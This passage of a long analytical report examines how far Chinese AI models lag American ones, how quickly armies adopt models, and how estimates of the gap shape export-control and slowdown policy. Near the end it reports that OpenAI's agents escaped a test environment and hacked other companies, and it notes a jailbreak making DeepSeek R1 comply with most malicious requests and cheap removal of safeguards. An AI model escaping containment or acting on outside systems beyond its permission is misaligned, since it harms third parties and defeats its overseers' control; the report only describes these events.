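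A lasting divergence requires the acceleration to continue, with each improvement speeding up the next, so that the leader is always on a steeper part of the curve. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that runaway acceleration "could still go either way". Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. But a shortage of compute could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

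Such a cap would limit the leaders' advantage but would also make chip supply more important. A laboratory with many AI researchers but few chips would have more ideas than it could test.

#### The leaders reveal less

How fast a follower catches up depends partly on what it can learn about the leaders' work. American companies no longer publish many details of their models, and they keep some of the strongest models from the public. Anthropic's cuts to the METR assessment removed confidential information that, in the company's words, "could accelerate other AI developers". If research also speeds up, each undisclosed discovery gives the leaders a larger advantage.

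But rivals can learn a laboratory's secrets from its products as well as its publications. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which one laboratory releases a model with a new advance and its rivals then work out how it was done. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results against Mythos 5 suggest that withholding a model may not protect the leader for long either.

The trend towards secrecy is also uneven. OpenAI published its pretraining record even though it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curves show rivals that large improvements in pretraining were still possible, though not how either company achieved them. This knowledge could help a laboratory with few chips decide where to use them.

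### The case that the lag will close

#### Chips, electricity and people

Chinese chipmakers are increasing their output quickly, and more compute would let Chinese laboratories do more research of their own. The difficulty is that the rest of the world is increasing its output too. Huawei's chips for 2026 have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. If Huawei tripled the computing power it produced every year while Nvidia only doubled its own, Huawei would need about eight years to draw level:

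ln(23 / 0.88) / ln(3 / 2) ≈ 8

Chinese developers already do well with much less compute, so China doesn't need equal compute to build equally good models. Chinese chips could help close the gap earlier than this calculation suggests, but a substantial effect in 2027 is unlikely unless manufacturing improves much faster than it did in 2026 or Beijing admits more foreign chips.

Electricity helps China mainly because shortages limit the United States. If American companies can buy chips but can't get enough grid power to run them, their progress slows while China's continues. But American companies can build data centers abroad or generate their own power, and China still has to obtain the chips.

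China's large supply of researchers is a stronger advantage, but AI-assisted research could make it less valuable. If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved this. A Chinese laboratory with equally good staff but weaker AI tools would lose some of the benefit of its talent.

#### Imitation is getting faster

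Cloutier and colleagues make the best statistical case that the gap is closing. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each period in the history of language models.

| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek R1 | 8.5 |
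| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The time Chinese developers took to match the first model of each period roughly halved from one period to the next. If it halved again, they would need two or three months in the next period.

Three periods, however, are too few to establish a law. The first comparison is between American companies, because Meta built Llama. The result for the third period also depends on which closed model is the starting point. If it is GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third.

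Chinese companies can match the first model of each period faster while their lag behind the newest model stays roughly constant, because Western companies are also releasing models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with every 120 days in the period before it. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, both companies had released newer models.

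Lambert thinks Chinese developers could also gain ground because they build openly on each other's work, so a breakthrough at one laboratory can spread quickly to all of them. In Silicon Valley, technical secrets spread informally, when researchers chat with friends after work. If a discovery made training 100 times cheaper, Chinese developers might therefore exploit it sooner. That would raise r, whereas imitating American models alone does not. But American companies can read the same Chinese publications and have more chips for applying what they learn, so China would need to keep some of its discoveries to itself or use them better.

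#### Limits on the leaders

The lag could close quickly if American laboratories slowed down. In the basic catch-up model, a follower with strong ties would take 3.8 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely, and a follower with weak ties would take 10.1 months. Each time is slightly longer than the follower's lag before the pause, because the follower has less to absorb as the gap closes and so slows down.

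Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would commit to staying below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If American companies observed such limits and Chinese companies didn't, Chinese models could catch up.

A limit on pretraining would still allow progress through reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that laboratories could respond by improving models further with reinforcement learning and by looking for better training methods while they waited. They could use those methods as soon as the limit rose. Chinese and American released models might be equally capable for a few months while the American laboratories still knew more about training.

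Chinese developers might also slow down as they approached the limit, since they would have less to copy. Trying to go beyond it on their own would directly test how strong their research is. Observers would learn more about the two sides' abilities from such a pause than from years of measuring the lag behind a leader that keeps advancing.

### What forecasters expect

In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave one of the few published estimates of the chance that China will catch up. He told a conference in Beijing that there was a less than 20 percent chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years, Bloomberg reported. He said that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

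Lin's estimate of a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leaders in three to five years is equivalent to only about 4 to 7 percent a year, if the chance is the same each year. But the lag could fall below three months without that happening.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), told the same conference that the gap might be widening despite the excitement over Chinese open models, though he gave no probability. The average lag on Epoch AI's index did grow, from about four months in 2025 to about six in the first eight months of 2026. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about two months of the frontier on a different index.

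Lin and Tang know the limits of Chinese laboratories firsthand, which makes their caution more informative than a rival's dismissal. But they also had reasons to stress those limits, since Chinese companies compete for chips, investment and government support. Neither had yet seen Kimi K3 or the acceleration that METR later measured.

Lambert made a more specific forecast in February 2026. He thought that by far the most likely outcome was that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. So far that looks slightly too pessimistic about open models. Epoch AI's stricter rule gave a gap of six months for early 2026, its looser rule gave four, and Raschka's index gave about three in December. All these figures are still consistent with Lambert's broader view that open models will keep following without catching up.

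The gap also depends on how much AI speeds up research at the American frontier, and forecasts of this differ. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's figures, expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Pachocki thinks breakthroughs in training methods could begin in 2027, with AI contributing to them. Neither forecast includes a probability or an estimate of how quickly Chinese laboratories would follow.

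Recent experience gives little reason to trust precise forecasts of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI-assisted research closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a factor of about 2. Either Greenblatt was too cautious or METR attributed too much of the change to AI, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

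### What to look for in 2027

Some observations would help to distinguish between these possibilities within a year.

| Observation | Favours a lasting or widening lag | Favours a closing lag |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag on Epoch AI's index | Six months or more, and rising | Under three months for most of the year |
| Time to match the first model of a new kind | Six months or more | Three months or less |
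| Progress at American laboratories | Speeds up again as AI does more of the research | Stays at its 2026 pace or slows |
| Progress at Chinese laboratories | Stays the same while the American pace rises | Speeds up by as much, or more |
| Original advances | Chinese models mostly reproduce American ones | American laboratories need months to match a Chinese advance |

The average lag is the most direct evidence, but it has to cover several releases from each side, because one strong release early in 2027 would be weak evidence about the rest of the year.

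Anthropic's future pace of progress would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. Progress should continue at about the 2026 rate if the company gained a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, but accelerate further if AI-assisted research is compounding. Similar audits of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

OpenAI's pretraining loss would be a separate test. If it went back to falling at something like the old rate, that would support gw's view that the company had released two years of delayed progress at once. Another year of falling at the 2026 rate would be hard to explain that way.

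Chinese laboratories would need the same scrutiny, because faster American progress widens the lag only if they don't speed up as well. Outsiders could measure the pretraining loss of some Chinese models, since developers who publish a model's weights sometimes include the version from before post-training. Comparing the two countries would require running American models on the same text, which only the developers can do for closed models.

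## What is a lead of several months worth?

If the best American model stays three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, how much that lead matters depends on how long people take to adopt a new model. In most of an economy and most of an army, adoption takes longer than nine months, so many American organisations would still be using models no better than China's newest.

### Economic power and diffusion

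Jeffrey Ding, who built the AI Potential Index, argues that a country gains more economic power from spreading a technology than from inventing it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) defines innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread innovations through its economy. If a country is much better at one than the other, its inventions are a poor guide to its future growth.

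A country with an older model can gain more than the leader if more of its workers use it. In a made-up example, the leading country's model makes its users 10 percent more productive, but only 20 percent of workers use it, so total output rises by about 2 percent. A second country's older model adds only 8 percent, but 40 percent of workers use it, so output rises by about 3.2 percent.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) supports the argument with two historical cases. In the late nineteenth century, the United States trailed Europe in science but spread new machinery widely, and it became the leading economy. After 1945, the Soviet Union was strong in research but poor at spreading civilian technology, and its growth slowed. Central planning also damaged the Soviet economy in other ways, so that case doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion.

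For modern China, Ding used the Global Innovation Index, which a United Nations agency publishes every year. China's average rank was around 14th on measures of innovation capacity and around 47th on measures of diffusion capacity. Ding calls this gap a diffusion deficit.

Those rankings predate ChatGPT, and language models may spread more easily than earlier technologies. An office worker can use a chatbot with only a phone, whereas automating a production line requires new machines and trained staff. The Chinese government is also pushing adoption. Luong reports that the State Council made adoption the central aim of its AI policy in August 2025 and that Beijing subsidises access to models. The deficit may therefore be smaller for AI than for cloud computing or industrial software.

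Ding (2023) testified to the US Senate that his claim concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

A lead of months can be worth a lot to an individual company. Customers pay extra for the best model when a task is hard, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about fifty times as much as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

### Do cheap Chinese models refute the diffusion deficit?

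People around the world use Chinese open-weight models heavily. Three measures support this, each with a different weakness.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 41% of model downloads from Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Leaves out closed models; one user may download a model many times |
| Derivatives | Over 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, March 2026 | Includes compressed copies and abandoned experiments |
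| Traffic | 111 of 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | Covers one marketplace; counts tokens, not their value |

The download figure, reported by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It puts China ahead of the United States, but only among models that people can download, which excludes nearly all the leading American ones. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same model every night.

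Luong's count of Qwen derivatives is better evidence that developers build on Chinese work, since someone had to modify a Qwen model to make each one. It doesn't show how many of the derivatives anyone uses.

Traffic is the closest of the three to actual use. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, but these totals appear to cover only the nine most-used models. The article doesn't give the nationality of the models that account for the other 80 trillion tokens. Even if all of them were American, Chinese models would have 53 percent of the traffic.

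However, OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out developers' own services, the large cloud companies and consumer apps, which are how most people use GPT, Claude and Gemini. Tokens also differ in price. In January 2026, according to Luong, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although Artificial Analysis gave them the same score. If those prices applied to all nine models, the almost sixfold Chinese lead in tokens would shrink to 1.4 to 1 in spending.

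Companies increasingly send easy tasks to cheap models and keep expensive ones for complex reasoning and important code. A June survey by the bank UBS, which 龙 cites, found that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. American developers therefore earn the most from their lead on tasks that are too hard for a model six months older. As Chinese models improve, they can handle more of these tasks, and American developers need to add new abilities to keep charging more.

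Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, which obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The investigation also found that much of this use was hard to trace, because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it. All three usage measures miss such cases.

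None of this directly refutes Ding. When an American company runs Qwen, Chinese technology has spread, but the United States gets the productivity gain. China's diffusion deficit concerns adoption in Chinese factories, hospitals and offices, which foreign downloads don't measure.

China could still gain from foreign use in other ways. Luong argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. The effect is weaker for a downloaded model than for an online service, because the developer doesn't see what users do with it and learns only from the changes they publish. Luong's argument is stronger for Chinese industry, where cheap models in factories and robots could produce data that American developers can't easily obtain.

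The House Homeland Security Committee fears dependence on Chinese models. Some new licences for these models require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company that has downloaded an older model can keep running it, so a Chinese developer has more power over future versions than over those already in use.

### Why armies take longer than the lag

Before an army can use a newly released model, it has to buy or license it, check it for security flaws and install it on networks that may have no internet connection. It also has to connect the model to its own data, test it on military tasks and train people to use it.

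*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes how the US armed forces approve new software. Permission to run it on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. In the Army, permission for an office network doesn't cover equipment in the field, which needs a separate assessment. Testers must use data that the contractor did not train on, and the services label their data differently. Even if the Air Force has approved a program that predicts engine faults, the Navy can still require a completely new evaluation before using it on ships.

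The lag between two armies therefore depends on more than the models:

Lag in the field = lag between models + Chinese adoption time − American adoption time

If Chinese models are six months behind and both armies take a year to adopt one, the Chinese army is six months behind in the field. If the Chinese army needs six months instead, the two armies are even. If it needs three, it is three months ahead despite China's weaker laboratories.

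Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, worries in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the US government will be slow to use them, while China will get there later but adopt them faster.

### What the Chinese army is buying

The best public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its purchasing records. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They checked a sample by hand.

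The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two. Eleven of the 15 most successful were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. But almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that report no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Some probably have undisclosed ties to the state.

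The sums were small compared with China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May through December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent, which doesn't match their counts).

The study omits classified contracts, so it can't measure total military spending on AI. It also defines AI broadly enough to include virtual reality and logistics systems. Its clearest finding is that newer commercial firms sell to the PLA. This gives only weak support to the claim in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that China can put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow".

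A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), reviewed more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. The PLA wanted tools to find American ships and submarines, create and detect deepfakes, and help commanders make decisions. It sees decision aids partly as a way to make up for its own officers' weaknesses. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

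Such deadlines suggest that the PLA can start experiments quickly, but they don't show how long a successful prototype takes to reach ordinary units, which is the delay that matters in the field.

#### DeepSeek and other domestic models

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* covers the following period. Over six months in 2025, dozens of PLA purchasing documents explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek, a tiny number on a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to a company in Shanxi province whose computers mainly use Huawei chips.

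Chinese military researchers have proposed DeepSeek for drones, electronic warfare and command systems. But experts at an army academy warned that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In fact, DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so either the experts were comparing other versions or the army's knowledge of the models was still shallow.

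More recent notices show interest in several Chinese developers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a summary of the House investigation, mentions an October 2024 request to run Z.ai's GLM models on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a training range where staff practise cyberattacks. The committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

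Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that some Chinese military researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. For such work, access to American models matters more than how far Chinese models lag behind them.

### How fast the US military adopted AI in 2026

In January 2026 the US defence secretary ordered that the armed forces get the newest AI models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, made this a main criterion for buying models.

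Adoption has been broad but slower than that. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

| Date | Use of GenAI.mil | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 users at launch | Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million daily users | Constantin |
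| September 2026 | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |
| September 2026 | About half a million "power users" | Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* |

The platform serves just over 3 million people, so about two-thirds of them used it that week. No comparable figure exists for the PLA, so nobody can say from public evidence which military uses language models more.

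New suppliers took much longer than 30 days. The Pentagon was already adding ChatGPT in early February, but staff could not use it until 31 August, and then only for unclassified work such as planning and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That delay of more than six months is as long as China's average lag in models. Later versions may arrive faster now that the supplier has approval.

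The US military lost more time to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and by September it had moved about 90 percent of the affected classified systems to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The military had thus spent more than half a year replacing one frontier model with others.

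User numbers also overstate what people can do with the tools. One official told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and the Pentagon was already teaching some sailors to build agents in July. But if the estimate is roughly right, restrictions on use matter more than a few months of model progress.

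Some obstacles to military adoption of AI have little to do with software. In August the Carnegie Endowment blamed entrenched military culture, slow bureaucracy and a weakened defence industry. It expected a total war with a rival such as China to lower most of these barriers. Peacetime adoption may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly either army would use its best models in a war.

### Two cases where months could matter

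#### Finding software flaws first

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in common software that earlier models and human experts have missed. Until a rival has an equally good model, only one side knows about these flaws. That side can have them repaired, or keep them secret and use them to break into the rival's computers.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview but limited it to selected customers because of its hacking ability. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was about as good at building complete attacks. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had about five months before anyone could download a comparable model. The committee adds that removing such a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

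The committee concluded that we can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in such areas, but a five-month lag is close to that assumption. The larger change is that criminals and small states can now download the ability too.

A head start helps defenders only if their model finds most of the flaws that the rival's model will later find, software makers fix them, and users install the fixes before the rival catches up. Much depends on how fast users install them. If users update half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, 3 percent are still vulnerable after five months, compared with 56 percent if it takes six months to update half.

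The main objection is that repair is usually too slow. Hospitals and factories may run old software for years, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers also don't always need the best model. Hackers breached several South Korean banks in September and October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A government that wants to use the flaws to attack has to keep them secret. Both countries use much of the same software, so this secrecy leaves the government's own companies exposed to anyone else who finds the flaws.

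#### Progress that feeds on itself

A more far-reaching claim is that a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research and each better model speeds it up further. Suppose the leader doubles its capability in six months, doubles it again in three, then in one and a half, and so on. After a little over 11 months, it has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable. A follower on the same path but six months behind has not finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than eight times as capable as the follower, even though the lag is still six months.

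The claim needs three premises:

1. The acceleration continues long enough to matter, and doesn't run into a shortage of chips, experiments or new ideas.
2. The follower can't share in it by copying, stealing or rediscovering the leader's methods.
3. The leader can turn better models into economic or military power before the follower catches up or reacts.

There is some evidence that such a process has started, since AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the acceleration will continue. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, disputes the second premise, arguing that rivals now reproduce advances within months or even weeks because ideas spread through publications, open models and the movement of researchers. That has been true so far, but a leader whose methods improved every week could be far ahead by the time a rival reproduced any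 one of them.

The main objection is to the third premise. Horowitz points out that a technical breakthrough doesn't guarantee that governments will adopt it, and that progress may be steady, with no single decisive moment, leaving armies to take up or ignore each improvement. A country whose model designs a better missile would also still need a factory to make it.

Supporters can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would speed up adoption too, by writing the software, running the tests and planning the production. It might also act mainly through computer networks, where it would need no new factories. This reply is strongest for hacking and weakest for ships, aircraft and other things people have to build.

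## How do judgements of the lag shape policy?

Governments acted on beliefs about the gap long before anyone could measure it in months. Chinese leaders have cited their country's lag as a reason for spending and self-reliance. In the United States, supporters of export controls have defended them whether the American lead looked large or small. In 2026 the leading American laboratories asked for limits on their own progress, and the debate turned to how much delay a lead of a few months would allow.

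### China: a gap to close

In its national plan of July 2017, which followed AlphaGo's victory, the State Council gave China's lag as a reason to act. It wrote that China lacked major original results and trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan's targets were somewhat more modest than Eric Schmidt's summary of them. For example, the State Council aimed for China to lead the world in only some areas of AI by 2025.

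These targets are too vague to score exactly. By the end of 2025, Chinese developers made the best open-weight models, which arguably meets the target for that year, although their models still trailed the best closed ones by months.

Jin and colleagues note that technological self-reliance was a national priority in both the 13th and 14th five-year plans, which covered 2016 to 2025. The first of those plans came more than six years before the US chip controls of October 2022, so the controls strengthened an aim China already had. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's senior leaders to face up to the country's gaps in AI and redouble their efforts. In its guidelines for the current plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for the use of AI throughout the economy.

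Being behind also gives China a reason to favour open models, because developers who can download a model don't need a foreign company's permission to use it. Xi called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in July 2026, just as Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

Chinese officials see a foreign lead in AI as a security threat, much as American officials would see a Chinese lead. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, ABC News reported. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. Chinese leaders therefore want both faster development and tighter control of the risks.

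### The United States: "as large of a lead as possible"

Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends continued. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

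Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that kind of limit in September 2022 at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced its chip controls three weeks later.

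Officials with a target of two generations can tell when they have done enough, but under Sullivan's target no measurement of China's lag would be a reason to stop, because any lead could be larger. Three years later, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy under Sullivan before joining Anthropic, testified to the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain and extend the American lead (Chhabra, 2025).

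#### The reaction to DeepSeek

On 6 January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, published an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. They argued that the new administration could establish a historic advantage, and that it needed strong export controls because China was trying to catch up. Two weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, and the advantage looked much smaller. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were now "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

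His conclusion stayed the same because it depended on how many chips future models would need, and only slightly on the current gap. The argument has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was somewhat worse than American models from a year earlier, which Amodei counted as another factor of two. A training cost eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been normal progress.
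2. Developers spend such savings on building better models, so the total they spend keeps rising.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. If China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least temporarily. They might then use it to build still better AI and make their lead permanent.

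The first two steps have held up well. American developers adopted the same efficient designs as DeepSeek and kept increasing their spending. The last step is harder to match with events. Amodei described two possible worlds, one in which both countries have powerful AI and one in which only the American side does. Neither matches the situation at the end of 2026, when China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and models a few months behind the best.

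This view also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the controls. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called them "incredibly successful" and said China had stayed close because of talented Chinese researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. By that reasoning, a wide gap would show that the controls work, and a narrow gap would show that they need tightening.

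Opponents of the controls have the same problem, though they draw the opposite conclusion. Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025, citing the growth of Chinese competitors and his company's shrinking share of the Chinese market. On this view, a narrow gap shows that the controls are useless, and better Chinese chips show that they backfire. To judge the controls' effect, both sides need to know how good Chinese models would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

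#### The AI Action Plan and Kimi K3

Beliefs about the gap between American and Chinese AI shaped the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan called for fewer regulations, more data centres, exports of American AI systems to friendly countries and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. It also instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation followed that September and provided new estimates of the gap.

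*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes three decisions US officials faced after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American technology. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had just written that the gap was down to weeks, told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

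Axios described another dilemma for the administration: strict safety rules could slow American companies while China sped up, but lax rules could allow the release of dangerous models. The measures that followed in the autumn targeted China. Three security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September, and the Commerce Department restricted their use of rented chips in November. By then Kimi K3 was well down the rankings, so the response continued after the estimate that had caused the alarm no longer held.

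### Britain: testing everyone's models

Britain has no separate lead to defend, because its one frontier laboratory belongs to an American company. It has tried to gain influence by testing models and bringing governments together. Its AI Security Institute works closely with CAISI. Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and China signed the resulting declaration. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a statement that China signed.

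Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out Britain's latest position on AI on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would commit them to keeping AI under human control, disclosing risks, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. The institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

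The announcement doesn't mention China or a lead, but China belongs to the G20, so the compact would need China's agreement. Britain can leave the lag out of its argument because it isn't trying to stay ahead of anyone, and for the same reason it can't slow frontier AI development by itself.

### The same estimate, opposite conclusions

Officials and companies have drawn opposite policies from similar beliefs about the gap.

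| Belief | Policy | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is small | Tighten the controls | Amodei, after R1 |
| The gap is small | Avoid strict controls and rules that might slow American companies | David Sacks, June 2025 |
| The gap is large | Extend the advantage | Amodei and Pottinger, before R1 |
| The gap is large | Use the time to regulate | Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 |

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated that China was three to six months behind, Reuters reported. Amodei had estimated seven to ten months for DeepSeek's V3. Both men thought China was close, but they disagreed about the effects of chip sales. Amodei thought sales would give China the one thing it lacked. Sacks worried that if American companies couldn't sell abroad, other countries would build on Chinese technology.

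That disagreement depends on how much chips add to Chinese progress, how quickly Huawei could replace Nvidia, and how much influence a country gains by supplying others, so measuring the lag can't settle it.

Anthropic combines two of the positions in the table. It argues that stricter controls and action against distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would make caution easier, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also says that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American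 models.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be exceptional, since the longest Epoch AI has recorded is 14 months, in May 2024. That episode is a rough test of whether a long lead encourages caution. Congress passed no law on frontier models while the lead lasted, and American companies kept racing one another. A longer lead over China removes one reason to hurry, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with each other.

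### The slowdown debate of 2026

The debate about the lead became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The letter's premise was that no company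 or country could slow down alone without losing ground. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that any slowdown would therefore have to be collective, and that each participant would need a way to verify that the others were complying.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States wouldn't lose its lead through coordinated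 pacing.

Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, which is far longer than China's lag of three to eight months. If the United States had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to secure, it could delay on its own. With the shorter lead, it would need China to slow down too.

#### The wait of 60 to 90 days

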